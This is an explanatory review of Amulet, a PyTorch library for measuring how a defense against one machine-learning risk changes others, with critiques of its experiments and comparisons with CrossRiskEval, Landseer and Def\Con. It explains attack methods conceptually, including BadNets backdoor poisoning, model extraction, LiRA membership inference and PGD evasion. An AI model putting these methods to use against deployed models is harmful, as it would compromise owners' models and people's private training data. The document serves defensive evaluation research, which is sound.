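# Amulet, a Python library for testing how machine learning defenses affect other risks

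## Why a defense against one risk must be tested against others

Amulet is an open-source Python library that measures how a defense for one weakness of a machine learning model changes the model's other weaknesses. A developer can harden a model against one kind of attack, run other kinds of attack on it, and see whether they work better or worse than before. Asim Waheed, Vasisht Duddu, Rui Zhang, Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan wrote the library and describe it in *AMULET* (2025).

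Most of the models in question are classifiers, which learn from training records to assign a label to an input, such as a photograph or a census record. Here, a risk is a way such a model can fail in security, privacy or fairness. An attack is a procedure that causes such a failure in a given model. A defense is meant to counter one risk, usually by changing the training data, the training process or how the trained model handles inputs.

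An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly. In adversarial training, developers defend against this by searching for the most damaging change to each training record within a fixed limit and training the model to give the right label anyway. The effect on the model's resistance to altered inputs is an intended interaction, because the defense was designed to reduce that risk. But the same training can make the model memorize altered copies of its training records, so that its outputs on those records differ more from its outputs on other records. Anyone who can query the model then has a better chance of working out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which matters a good deal if the set came from a clinic or a dating app. This effect on privacy is an unintended interaction. Unintended interactions can also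 be beneficial. For example, some methods for making a model treat demographic groups alike also make it harder to infer a person's race or sex from the model's answers.

Waheed and colleagues point out that regulators in several jurisdictions are drafting rules that would require developers to assess their models against different risks. A developer who tests each defense only against its own target has not done that. Amulet covers eight risks, three to security, four to privacy and one to fairness:

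- Evasion: an attacker alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong.
- Poisoning: an attacker slips malicious records into the training data, either to lower accuracy or to plant a backdoor, a wrong answer that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.
- Unauthorized model ownership: someone copies the model outright, or trains a stolen model on its outputs.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out whether a specific record was in the training data.
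- Attribute inference: an attacker works out a hidden attribute, such as race, that was not among the model's inputs.
- Data reconstruction: an attacker recovers training data from the model's outputs, often the average record of a class and sometimes individual records.
- Distribution inference: an attacker works out a statistic of the whole training set, such as the proportion of women in it.
- Discriminatory behavior: the model produces systematically different outcomes for different demographic groups, with no attacker needed.

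### Predicting side effects from overfitting and memorization

The list comes from *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), an earlier paper by three of the same people (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023). They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. To explain why unintended interactions happen, they surveyed published studies of seven defenses and conjectured that two properties of trained models underlie these interactions, overfitting and memorization.

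Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training records and its accuracy on new ones. Memorization concerns a single record, and the authors measure it by imagining the model trained twice:

mem = P(correct label, trained with the record) − P(correct label, trained without it)

A memorization score near one means that the model classifies the record correctly only because it was trained on it. Overfitting and memorization can occur separately. On a small synthetic dataset, Duddu and colleagues produced overfitting without memorization by adding noise only to the test records, and memorization without overfitting by pushing the training records of the two classes close together. They expect both to occur together in real applications, and the rest of the framework relies on this assumption.

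Eight factors connect defenses and risks to these properties. Four describe the data and what the model learns from it: the number of training records, the number of attributes per record, how many classes have only a few examples (the "tail" of the distribution), and how far the model relies on attributes that stay predictive when the data change. Three come from training: the smoothness of the loss surface that the training algorithm descends, how distinguishable the model's behavior is between datasets, subgroups or models, and the distance from the training records to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one label to another. The eighth is the model's capacity, roughly its number of parameters. For each defense and each risk, Duddu and colleagues reviewed the literature and noted which factors increase or decrease with it.

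Their guideline for predicting an interaction compares these arrows. Differential privacy and evasion make a good worked case. Differentially private training, or DP-SGD, clips each record's contribution to a training step and adds noise, so that no single record has much influence on the model. It protects against membership inference and has no obvious connection to altered images. The defense and the risk nevertheless share three factors:

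| Shared factor | With differential privacy | With evasion | Suggested effect on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the decision boundary | Shorter | Easier when shorter | Rises |
| Smoothness of the loss surface | Lower | Easier when lower | Rises |
| Length of the tail | Works less well when longer | Easier when longer | Falls |

Arrows in the same direction suggest that the defense increases the risk, and arrows in opposite directions suggest that it reduces the risk. Here the factors disagree, and the guideline is to use "expert knowledge" to decide. Duddu and colleagues treat distance and smoothness as dominant because the defense changes them and evasion attacks exploit them, while the tail is a property of the dataset that the defense doesn't change. They therefore predict that differential privacy makes evasion easier, because records are nearer the boundary and a smaller alteration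 pushes them across. The last step is to test by experiment whether the other factors matter too.

Published experiments mostly agree with this prediction, though one study found that a differentially private model can be robust with suitable training settings. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Duddu and colleagues cite the same study for both distance arrows and for the interaction that the arrows are supposed to predict.

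New predictions are a better test, and the researchers made two. One was that training a model for group fairness should make data reconstruction harder, because it makes the model's outputs differ less between subgroups, and reconstruction attacks benefit from those differences. On census records with 10 attributes, fair training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95 and lowered the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 attributes, the error was 0.93 with or without fair training. The researchers had expected this too, because the extra attributes make reconstruction hard even without the defense.

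The other prediction was that explanations, which report how much each attribute contributed to an answer, would make distribution inference easier. An attacker who saw the explanations tried to tell whether women made up half of the training set or some other share, and did better than random guessing for most shares. When the other share was 10% and the model used 15 attributes, accuracy ranged from 65% to 81%, depending on the explanation method. With 35 attributes, it dropped to between 50% and 60%. These results show that explanations leak the property, but not that they leak more than the model's ordinary answers, because the test compared the attacker with random guessing.

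Two successes are limited evidence, and according to the paper, these pairs were chosen because working code for the attacks and defenses was already available. The survey found 14 pairs that nobody had studied. The Amulet paper later tested two of the remaining 12: adversarial training with attribute inference, and outlier removal with unauthorized model ownership. The guideline doesn't support confident predictions for several other pairs, because too few factors are known for outlier removal, poisoning and model theft. The arrows also show only correlations, and a different variant of the same defense might behave differently.

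All of this requires many experiments, and Duddu and colleagues ended their paper by announcing a software framework to run them systematically. Their research group, SSG, added in the post *Unintended Interactions among ML Defenses and Risks* (2024) that the framework could also be used to compare a new attack or defense with existing ones. The framework became Amulet, with funding from Intel, according to SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026).

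### Four requirements, and eleven libraries that fall short

Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 of the many existing libraries for testing models. They singled out Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as the broadest for security, ML-Doctor for privacy attacks and Fairlearn for fairness. They judged all 11 against four requirements they think a library for studying interactions must meet.

| Requirement | What the authors looked for | Result for the 11 libraries |
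|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Current attacks, defenses and metrics for different risks | Seven partly, none fully |
| Consistent | A uniform, easy-to-use interface | All except DPMLBench, a benchmark of private training |
| Extensible | A guide for contributors, with coding standards for full marks | Five fully, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox partly |
| Applicable | Evaluation of unintended interactions across risks | None |

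The criteria were written with Amulet in mind, which shows most in the last row. There, "applicable" means doing what Amulet was built to do, so a row of failures is roughly what one would expect from libraries built for other purposes.

The test of extensibility is also odd because it checks for a contribution guide, which measures documentation. Waheed and colleagues presumably chose it because a guide is easy to check for, but a library passes or fails on whether it has one, however clean or tangled its code is. They offer better evidence for Amulet itself, since they extended it to a language model and reported what had to change. They did not do the same with any of the other 11 libraries.

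The claim that no existing library is applicable also seems too strong. According to Waheed and colleagues, users of these libraries can at best examine intended interactions. But the documentation of Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists several forms of adversarial training, along with modules for membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction, poisoning and model extraction. It seems a user could train a model adversarially with the toolbox and then run its membership inference attack on that model, which would test the unintended interaction described at the start of this section. Judging by its module list, the toolbox has attacks for six of Amulet's eight risks. It also supports TensorFlow, scikit-learn and other frameworks, whereas Amulet works only with PyTorch.

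Waheed and colleagues can reply that the toolbox lists no module for fairness or distribution inference, and that none of the 11 libraries covers security, privacy and fairness together. To test how adversarial training affects discrimination, someone would have to train the model in one library and measure discrimination in another, such as Fairlearn. Each library has its own conventions for data and models, and attacks on different risks often assume different things about what the attacker knows. When results from two such libraries disagree, it is hard to tell whether the defense or these differences are responsible. This is a fair case for building a common library, but it supports a narrower claim than the survey makes. Amulet makes such tests uniform across all three kinds of risk, though some of them were possible before.

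### Newer tools with the same aim

Since Amulet's paper first appeared in September 2025, two other groups have published work on nearly the same problem. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) study it in large language models in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. Their method, CrossRiskEval, scores a model before and after a defense on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy, with five matched runs each. Across 32 defended models, they retained 166 comparisons, each pairing a defense with a risk it was not aimed at. The risk changed by a statistically significant amount in 128 of these (77.1%), rising in 83 and falling in 45.

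The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured a risk. One Mistral model, trained to unlearn harmful behavior, was no more willing than before to answer direct requests for private information. But when the researchers tried to extract email addresses from it, leakage was 60% higher than in the undefended model. This is a good reason to test with real attacks, as Amulet does. However, CrossRiskEval evaluates language models, and its nine measures do not cover evasion of image classifiers, poisoning or model theft.

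*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to competing with Amulet. It packages each defense in its own software container, runs the defenses alone and in combination, and scores every resulting model on accuracy, robustness, privacy and other metrics. The researchers got 11 of 35 published defenses working in the system, which gave more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They mainly study whether defenses weaken one another, rather than whether a single defense exposes the model to a new risk. The two questions overlap in practice, because a drop in the robustness score after someone adds a privacy defense is also an unintended interaction in Amulet's sense.

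SSG hopes that knowing the underlying factors will let practitioners foresee interactions between defenses without expensive experiments. It reports that a later technique from the group, which predicts whether two defenses conflict, was right for 27 of 30 new combinations. Sharma and colleagues compared their Landseer measurements with earlier findings for 15 pairs of defenses and contradicted some of those findings for three pairs. For two of the three, both involving fingerprinting (a way of recognizing stolen models), SSG's technique had predicted no conflict, but Landseer measured one. Sharma and colleagues allow that differences in methods, datasets and metrics may explain part of this, but the disagreement is still a reason to treat a prediction as a guide to what to test.

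Neither of the newer works covers everything Amulet does. Landseer's experiments use one image dataset, and the combinations that Sharma and colleagues describe in detail include no fairness defense. Amulet is better for testing how a single defense affects all eight risks. Landseer is better for studying several defenses at once, because Amulet cannot yet combine two that both act during training.

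## How the library is organised and what it contains

Waheed and colleagues sorted Amulet's code by risk. Each of the eight risks has its own branch, which holds the attacks that exploit it, the defenses against it and the metrics for measuring it. Each attack, defense and metric is a module. A user imports an attack with a path of the form `amulet.RISK.attacks.ATTACK`, and the paths for defenses and metrics follow the same pattern. The evasion attack, for example, is at `amulet.evasion.attacks.EvasionPGD`.

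| Risk | Attack | Defense | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Projected gradient descent (PGD) | Adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
| Poisoning | BadNets | Outlier removal | Accuracy on poisoned data |
| Unauthorized model ownership | Model extraction | Fingerprinting, watermarking | Accuracy, fidelity, error rates of the ownership check |
| Membership inference | LiRA | DP-SGD | Balanced accuracy, AUC, true positives at 1% false positives |
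| Attribute inference | Classifier trained on the model's outputs | None | Balanced accuracy, AUC |
| Data reconstruction | Model inversion | DP-SGD | Mean squared error, structural similarity |
| Distribution inference | Shadow models | None | Attack accuracy |
| Discriminatory behavior | None | Adversarial debiasing | Four gaps between groups, one ratio |

For text, there is also a poisoning attack, TextBadNets, and a defense against it, ONION.

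Amulet includes no attack for discriminatory behavior because this risk needs no attacker, so users measure it directly. Waheed and colleagues know of no defense with theoretical guarantees against distribution inference. In the first version of their paper, they credited DP-SGD with protecting against attribute inference, but their list of modules includes no defense against it.

Users can still test unintended interactions despite these gaps, because a test needs only a defense for one risk and a way to measure another. For images and tables, six defenses and eight risks make 48 pairs. In seven of these, the defense is meant to address the risk, which leaves 41 unintended interactions to explore. Excluding fingerprinting, which doesn't change the model, leaves 34.

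The bigger weakness is that no risk has more than one attack for images and tables. Waheed and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth, and they preferred methods with open-source code that several peer-reviewed articles had analyzed. Some of the methods are therefore old, which fits poorly with their own requirement that a library should offer current attacks: the reconstruction attack dates from 2015 and the extraction attack from 2016. Using a single, sometimes old attack also limits what a test can show, because a defense may stop that attack and fail against a stronger one. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) warned in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* that a poorly optimized attack can make a defense look effective. They tested adversarial training with several variants of AutoAttack, a stronger evasion attack than PGD, and reported the most damaging result.

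### How the attacks and defenses work

In a PGD attack, the attacker computes which small change to an input would most increase the victim model's error, makes the change, and repeats this many times. Whenever the total change exceeds the perturbation budget, the attacker trims it back to the limit. Adversarial training applies the same procedure to the training data. The developer looks for model parameters θ that solve

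min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is a training record, y its label, δ the change and ε the perturbation budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training takes care of the outer minimum.

In BadNets, the attacker adds a small pattern, such as a white square, to some training images and relabels them as a chosen class. A model trained on these images learns to link the pattern with that class and otherwise behaves normally. The defense, outlier removal, discards the training records that contribute least to correct predictions and retrains the model on the rest.

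To steal a model, an attacker sends it inputs, collects the answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. Amulet has two methods an owner can use to prove the theft. One is watermarking, in which the owner adds some out-of-place images with chosen labels to the training data. If another model gives those images the same odd labels, it is probably a copy. This kind of watermark is a backdoor planted by the owner, so using it conflicts with removing backdoors.

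Fingerprinting needs no such preparation. Amulet uses dataset inference, which relies on the fact that training records usually end up farther from a model's decision boundary than new records do. A stolen model inherits some of this pattern, so the owner uses a statistical test to look for it in the suspect model.

LiRA, the membership inference attack, is short for "likelihood ratio attack". The attacker trains many shadow models, which are imitations of the victim model built from similar data. Some are trained on the record in question and others aren't. The attacker compares how confident the two groups are in the record's correct label, then checks which group the victim model fits better. An "offline" version needs less computation because the attacker trains only shadow models without the record, then checks whether the victim model is unusually confident by comparison. LiRA's original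 evaluation used 256 shadow models, so the attack can take far more computation than training the victim model.

The other three privacy attacks are simpler to describe:

- For attribute inference, the attacker needs some records of people whose race or sex is already known. The attacker runs these through the victim model and trains a classifier to predict the attribute from its answers.
- For data reconstruction, the attacker starts with an arbitrary input and keeps adjusting it to raise the victim model's confidence in a chosen class. The result tends to resemble the average training record of that class.
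- For distribution inference, the attacker trains some shadow models on data with one proportion of women, say, and some on data with another. The attacker then judges which group the victim model resembles.

Adversarial debiasing, the fairness defense, uses a second network that learns to predict a person's demographic group from the main model's answers. Training penalizes the main model when these predictions succeed, so its answers reveal less about the group. This would explain why fairness methods can also hinder attribute inference, which relies on the same information.

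### What the metrics measure

A higher score can be good or bad, depending on the metric. High robust accuracy means the model resists altered inputs, but high accuracy on poisoned data means the backdoor works, because Amulet counts the attacker's chosen label as correct.

For membership and attribute inference, balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on records that have the property and one on records that don't, so guessing scores 50%. Waheed and colleagues report the highest balanced accuracy at any cutoff, which slightly overstates the attack's success because a real attacker would have to pick a cutoff without knowing the answers. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random record with the property above a random record without it. The third membership metric is the share of training records the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of non-training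 records. It can reveal an attack that is near chance on average but very reliable for a few people.

The reconstruction metrics compare the attacker's result with the average record of a class. A low error therefore shows that the model leaks what a typical member of the class looks like, not that it leaks any individual's record.

Amulet has five fairness metrics. Demographic parity is the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer:

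DP = | P(positive answer, group 0) − P(positive answer, group 1) |

True positive parity is the same gap among people whose correct label is positive, and false positive parity is the gap among people whose correct label is negative. Equalized odds is the sum of these two. All four metrics are zero when the groups are treated equally. The fifth metric, the p-rule, divides the lower group's rate of positive answers by the higher group's, so equal treatment gives 100%.

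### Running a test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether adversarial training makes a model easier to steal. The developer first loads the data as an `AmuletDataset`, which all the modules accept. Amulet comes with five datasets: FMNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, Census, and two collections of face photographs, LFW and CelebA. Developers can also convert their own data. Helper functions then set up and train a victim model, usually with a standard image architecture, VGG or ResNet.

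The developer next takes baseline measurements, starting by running `EvasionPGD` on the victim model to get its robust accuracy. The developer then passes the victim and a fresh model to `ModelExtraction`, which trains the fresh model on the victim's outputs, and uses `evaluate_extraction` to measure how well the extraction worked. `AdversarialTrainingPGD` then produces a defended victim, and the developer repeats both attacks on it. The change in robust accuracy is the intended interaction, and the change in the stolen model's fidelity is the unintended one. Waheed and colleagues repeated most of their experiments five or ten times because results vary between training runs.

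In the first version of the paper, Waheed and colleagues' sample code runs the evasion attack on the undefended model, then measures the defended model's accuracy on the resulting inputs. An attacker facing the defended model would design new inputs for it, which would usually do more damage. Copying the sample will therefore probably make the defense look better than it is, unless the user runs `EvasionPGD` again on the defended model.

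This kind of test works because nearly all the attacks and defenses take an ordinary PyTorch model and some settings as input. A defended model is also an ordinary PyTorch model, so the developer can give it to an attack on any other risk. The exception is poisoning attacks, which take a dataset because the attacker acts before there is a model. The developer then trains a victim model on the poisoned data. The output of each attack goes to the metrics for the same risk, so someone who adds a second membership inference attack can reuse the existing metrics if its output has the same format.

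At first, only a contribution guide and some automatic code-quality checks held contributors to these conventions. In the first version of the paper, Waheed and colleagues left abstract base classes, which are templates that fix a module's required functions and their inputs and outputs, to future work. The current version has them, along with a conformance test that fails the build when a module doesn't comply. These additions improve consistency, but the test can only check a module's form. A badly tuned attack with the right inputs and outputs would still pass, and would make every defense tested against it look effective.

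### Releases and use

Waheed and colleagues have worked on Amulet since 2019, well before they published the theory it now supports. They wrote the initial library by hand and used AI tools for the most recent work. SSG announced Amulet on May 20, 2024, with six defenses and eight attacks, and planned to release it that summer under the Apache license, which allows free reuse. The first version of the paper also lists six defenses, but only seven attacks. SSG didn't name the eight, so it's unclear whether the group dropped one or counted differently. Intel was already supporting the work.

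The library is on PyPI, the standard repository for Python packages, under the name `amuletml`. According to *Amuletml*, the package's entry on the security tracker Safety CLI, version 0.2.0 followed 0.1.0 on November 22, 2024. The notes for version 0.4.0 have a placeholder where the link to the list of modules should be. Version 0.6.0 has that link, and Waheed and colleagues also added an optional set of components for language models, which users working with images and tables don't have to install. The later release dates are less certain, but 0.6.0 probably came out after mid-January 2026, when another tracker still listed 0.5.0 as the latest version.

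There is little sign that anyone outside the group uses Amulet. DepScope's entry for *amuletml* showed five downloads a week and a single maintainer, and gave the package 0 of 20 points for popularity. PyPI download counts leave out people who install from the source code, as the developers recommend for reproducible work on graphics processors. Five a week is still very low for a library whose developers hope that outsiders will contribute most of the new attacks.

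### Combining defenses, and predicting when they conflict

The main limit of the design is that users can't combine two defenses that both act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD. Each has its own training routine, and if users run one after the other, the second can undo the first defense. This is a serious gap for practitioners, who often have to protect a model against several risks at once. Waheed and colleagues leave it to future work.

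Def\Con is SSG's technique for predicting conflicts between defenses, and Duddu and colleagues designed it to work without any training. It sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after training, and then asks a few questions:

1. Do both defenses act at the same stage? If so, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or all of the training data, because it overrides the earlier one. Otherwise they are compatible.
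2. If they act at different stages, does the earlier one make use of a risk, as a watermark makes use of a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
3. If it does, does the later defense reduce that risk, even as a side effect? If so, they conflict.

SSG's count for Def\Con is 7 correct predictions out of 8 for combinations from earlier studies, alongside the 27 out of 30 for new ones. The abstract of the Def\Con paper gives 90% and 86%. These don't match, since 7 of 8 is 87.5% and 27 of 30 is 90%. The reason is that the abstract uses balanced accuracy, here the average of the success rates on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs. Among the known combinations, Def\Con was right about four of five compatible pairs and all three conflicts:

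(80% + 100%) / 2 = 90%

Among the new ones, it was right about all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts, which gives 81%. Duddu and colleagues then tried other settings for the conflicting pairs. For one pair that Def\Con had wrongly called compatible, a data watermark and a model watermark, they found settings under which both worked. This left seven conflicts, of which Def\Con had predicted five:

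(100% + 71.4%) / 2 = 86%

SSG's count of 27 is from before this step, which would raise it to 28 of 30. Balanced accuracy is the more informative figure because most pairs are compatible. Always answering "no conflict" would have been right for 22 of the 30 new pairs, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%.

All five new conflicts that Def\Con predicted were much the same, with a defense that removes backdoors applied after a watermark built from a backdoor. It missed two others that no change of settings resolved. In one, an adversarially trained model lost much of its resistance to altered inputs when the researchers pruned it, deleting some of its parameters to remove a backdoor. In the other, fair training made fingerprinting fail, probably because it moved the decision boundary that the fingerprint depends on. Def\Con's questions cover only whether the later defense spoils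 the earlier one, so they can't catch damage that the earlier defense does to the later one.

Fingerprinting is a weak point more generally, as the disagreements with Landseer also suggest. One of the seven "correct" answers on known combinations is open to doubt. Duddu and colleagues count adversarial training and dataset inference as compatible, based on one earlier study, but in the Amulet paper Duddu, Zhang and their coauthors cite another in which dataset inference failed when adversarial training was also used. The two studies may have differed in setup, for example in whether the owner or the thief did the adversarial training.

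Duddu and colleagues also tested five sets of three defenses that Def\Con had marked as compatible, and found that all five worked. They did not test the ten pairs in which both defenses act during training. Def\Con predicts that all ten conflict, and these are the pairs that Amulet can't yet run.

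## Reproduced attacks and three interaction tests on images and tables

In the first version of their paper, Waheed and colleagues first ran the library's attacks on undefended models and compared the results with published ones. They mostly used CelebA because its photographs come with attributes such as sex, which let them study several risks with one dataset. The main models they attacked were four VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, which were trained to sort the photographs into two classes and classified about 91% of the test photographs correctly. They repeated each experiment ten times and reported the mean with its standard error, which estimates how much the mean might vary by chance.

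| Attack and measure | Earlier result | Amulet |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.8–3.5% | 3.8% |
| Model extraction: fidelity, CelebA | 81% (eight classes) | 94.6–94.8% (two classes) |
| Membership inference: balanced accuracy | 63.8% (CIFAR-10) | 60.7% online, 50.4% offline (overfit model) |
| Attribute inference: attack accuracy | 53–62% (several datasets) | 57% (CelebA) |
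| Data reconstruction: mean squared error, CelebA | 0.1 (eight classes) | 0.2 (two classes) |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that their results closely match earlier work, with some exceptions that they explain. That conclusion is fair for evasion. The attack was less effective on CelebA, where it left robust accuracy at 9% to 10%. They attribute this to CelebA's size, about 202,000 images compared with 60,000 in CIFAR-10. The number of classes might also matter, because the attacker has to push a CelebA photograph into the one wrong class but can push a CIFAR-10 image into any of nine.

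Poisoning also worked as expected. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset also used in the original BadNets study, the backdoor succeeded on 99% of triggered images. On CelebA it succeeded on 96% to 97%. An unpoisoned model assigned only about 8% of the triggered CelebA images to the attacker's class, close to its ordinary error rate. The poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones on normal photographs, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

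The earlier study's harder task could explain most of the gap in extraction. Its researchers combined three yes-or-no attributes into eight classes, so the victim and extracted models agreed only if they matched on all three. If they matched on each attribute 94% of the time, independently, they would match on all three 0.94³ ≈ 83% of the time. Waheed and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the victim models in the earlier study were more overfit.

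### Membership inference is the weakest reproduction

LiRA was barely better than guessing at identifying the training records of a well-trained CelebA model, so Waheed and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to overfit. Its accuracy was 94.2% on its training records and 76.8% on new ones. The online version of LiRA, which uses shadow models trained with and without the record being tested, reached a balanced accuracy of 60.7% against this model, close to the 63.8% in the original study.

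The results are much further apart on the measure that LiRA's inventors recommend. The original attack identified 8.4% of training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others, which is 84 times better than guessing. Amulet's version identified 2.7% while wrongly flagging 1%, which is 2.7 times better than guessing. The datasets differ, so the numbers needn't agree, but Amulet's version shows little of the original attack's ability to identify a small number of records reliably.

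The offline version of the attack did no better than random guessing, with an AUC of 0.49. Users will be tempted to choose it to save computation, but here they would have concluded that the overfit model leaked nothing, although the online attack shows that it did. They also could not have seen whether DP-SGD or any other defense reduced the leak.

### Two privacy results that are hard to interpret

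The attribute inference results on CelebA fall within the published range. For Census, Waheed and colleagues report an accuracy of about 65% for race and 59% for sex, compared with 56% and 58% in the original study. But in their later interaction test, the attack on the undefended Census model is 58.6% accurate for race and 65.1% for sex, so they probably swapped the labels in one place. Whichever labels are correct, the attack beats the original by at least seven points on one attribute. This isn't a close match, though a stronger attack is not a drawback in a testing library.

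They attribute the higher data reconstruction error to having two broad classes instead of eight narrow ones, since people in a broad class look less alike. This is plausible, but an error of 0.2 may also mean that the attack recovered very little. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-gray picture has an error of at most 0.25 against any image, and usually much less against an average face, which is mostly mid-tones. Including the error for a gray picture would have made the result easier to judge.

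The baseline results don't include distribution inference or discriminatory behavior, so they don't show whether Amulet's distribution inference attack or its metrics for discriminatory behavior reproduce published findings.

### Adversarial training and attribute inference

The first interaction test checks whether a model that resists altered inputs also reveals more about people's race or sex. Waheed and colleagues used Census and LFW, and set aside half of the training data for the attacker. They trained models with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.1 and ran the attribute inference attack on each. The table gives robust accuracy for the adversarially trained model, with the undefended model's figure in brackets.

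| Dataset and perturbation budget | Robust accuracy | Attack accuracy, race | Attack accuracy, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, no defense | – | 58.6% | 65.1% |
| Census, 0.1 | 76.0% (20.9%) | 60.6% | 67.4% |
| LFW, no defense | – | 66.8% | 76.6% |
| LFW, 0.06 | 33.3% (17.2%) | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| LFW, 0.1 | 19.3% (17.2%) | 67.8% | 75.8% |

The researchers treated changes of less than five points, or within one standard error, as insignificant. By this rule, adversarial training had no significant effect on Census, where the attack gained about two points on each attribute.

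Five points is a coarse threshold for such a weak attack, though. Guessing is 50% accurate, so the attacker's advantage over guessing on race grew by almost a quarter, from 8.6 points to 10.6. For both attributes, accuracy also rose with each increase in budget. But each total rise is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. More runs could show whether there is a small leak.

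The LFW results are inconclusive. The largest increase in accuracy for race, 5.6 points, was only slightly bigger than its standard error and disappeared at the next budget, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. The defense also mostly failed. At a budget of 0.1, the adversarially trained model was barely more robust than the undefended one, so the test provides little evidence about what a robust model would leak.

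The evidence is better read as inconclusive about whether adversarial training affects attribute inference. Waheed and colleagues say this too, but it conflicts with their earlier statement that adversarial training has no significant impact.

### Outlier removal and model theft

To decide which records outlier removal discards, Amulet scores each training record by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member of a group contributes to the group's result:

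value of record i = average over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a random group of the other training records, with its size also chosen at random, and v(S) is how well a model trained on S predicts held-out records. A record has a high value if adding it to S usually improves the predictions and a negative value if it usually makes them worse. A mislabeled photograph should score low, because training on it makes the model more likely to give similar photographs the wrong label.

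Computing this directly would require training a model on every possible group. Amulet instead uses a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a record by a vote among the most similar training records. For this classifier, computing exact values requires little more than sorting the training records by their distance from each held-out record.

The researchers removed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training records, retrained the victim model and then stole it.

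| Dataset | Victim accuracy: none, 10%, 40% removed | Fidelity: none, 10%, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.60, 81.80, 77.61 | 99.12, 98.88, 99.00 |
| LFW | 81.40, 80.78, 78.25 | 94.55, 94.31, 93.46 |
| FMNIST | 83.51, 79.19, 75.22 | 92.89, 90.61, 88.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.65, 75.35, 70.50 | 86.52, 84.66, 83.61 |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that outlier removal doesn't meaningfully affect model theft. This is clearly right for Census and LFW. On FMNIST and CIFAR-10, however, removing 40% of the records lowered fidelity by 4.1 and 2.9 points, which is three to four times the standard error of the difference. Theft probably got slightly harder there, but nobody would use outlier removal to prevent it, since it also lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 13 points. The test also lacks a control that removes the same number of records at random, so the small effect might come from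 having less training data.

The paper's explanation for the loss of accuracy contradicts its description of the defense. Waheed and colleagues say the defense discards the records with the lowest influence, but they attribute the loss to Shapley values identifying the records with the highest influence, whose removal can degrade accuracy. Removing the least useful tenth of CIFAR-10 should do little harm, so an eight-point drop looks more like the result of removing the most useful tenth. This isn't proof, because rare but correctly labeled images that the model needs can also get low scores. Users can check the code to see which end of the ranking the module discards, which matters because a defense that keeps poisoned records and discards good ones would be worse than no defense.

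### Adversarial training and model theft

The paper's most interesting claim comes from the remaining test, which suggests that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal. Waheed and colleagues trained victim models on four datasets with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.10 and extracted a stolen model from each. The stolen models' fidelity to their victims often rose with the budget. They suggest that adversarial training makes the decision boundary more predictable and therefore easier to copy. They recommend repeating the test with stronger defenses and newer architectures, because the effect might be an artifact of weak training.

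A rise from a small budget to a large one doesn't show that an adversarially trained model is easier to steal than an ordinary one. For that, one needs the fidelity of a model stolen from an undefended victim, which their results for this test don't include. Their outlier removal test does, on the same four datasets. They don't make the comparison themselves, but it is easy to do:

| Dataset | Fidelity with no defense (outlier test) | Fidelity at budgets 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 | Victim accuracy at 0.01 and 0.10 |
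|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.12 | 95.30, 96.44, 96.95, 98.34 | 82.27, 84.06 |
| FMNIST | 92.89 | 92.42, 94.76, 95.78, 96.16 | 84.81, 80.58 |
| LFW | 94.55 | 87.91, 89.11, 90.73, 99.74 | 81.04, 65.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.52 | 83.94, 79.17, 78.94, 86.77 | 80.85, 62.65 |

Only five of the 16 defended models had higher fidelity than the undefended one, and one of these, on CIFAR-10, was higher by only a quarter of a point. On Census, every adversarially trained model was harder to copy than the undefended model. On CIFAR-10, fidelity first fell by more than seven points and then returned to where it started. By then, the victim's accuracy varied widely between runs (62.65 ± 15.41).

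The highest value, 99.74% on LFW, is the least convincing. The victim's accuracy had dropped to 66%, and its robust accuracy averaged 60%, nearly as high. A model that gave almost every face the same answer would produce this pattern, because small alterations wouldn't change its answer and an attacker could copy it almost perfectly by learning that one answer. This probably happened in at least some of the runs. In the attribute inference test, with the same dataset and budget, adversarial training gave 81% accuracy but only 19% robust accuracy, so training at this budget seems unstable.

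The FMNIST results are the best evidence for the claim. At the three larger budgets, fidelity was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than without a defense, and the victim model remained fairly accurate. That would be a real but small increase in risk on one dataset.

Even this comparison is rough, because the two tests seem to have used different settings. Undefended Census models had an accuracy of 81.95% in the adversarial training test and 84.60% in the outlier test, while undefended FMNIST models had 85.67% and 83.51%. The different settings could also explain some of the differences in fidelity. A proper test would steal the undefended and defended models under identical conditions, which Amulet makes easy. The current results don't support a general claim that adversarial training makes models easier to steal.

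### Two versions of correct fidelity

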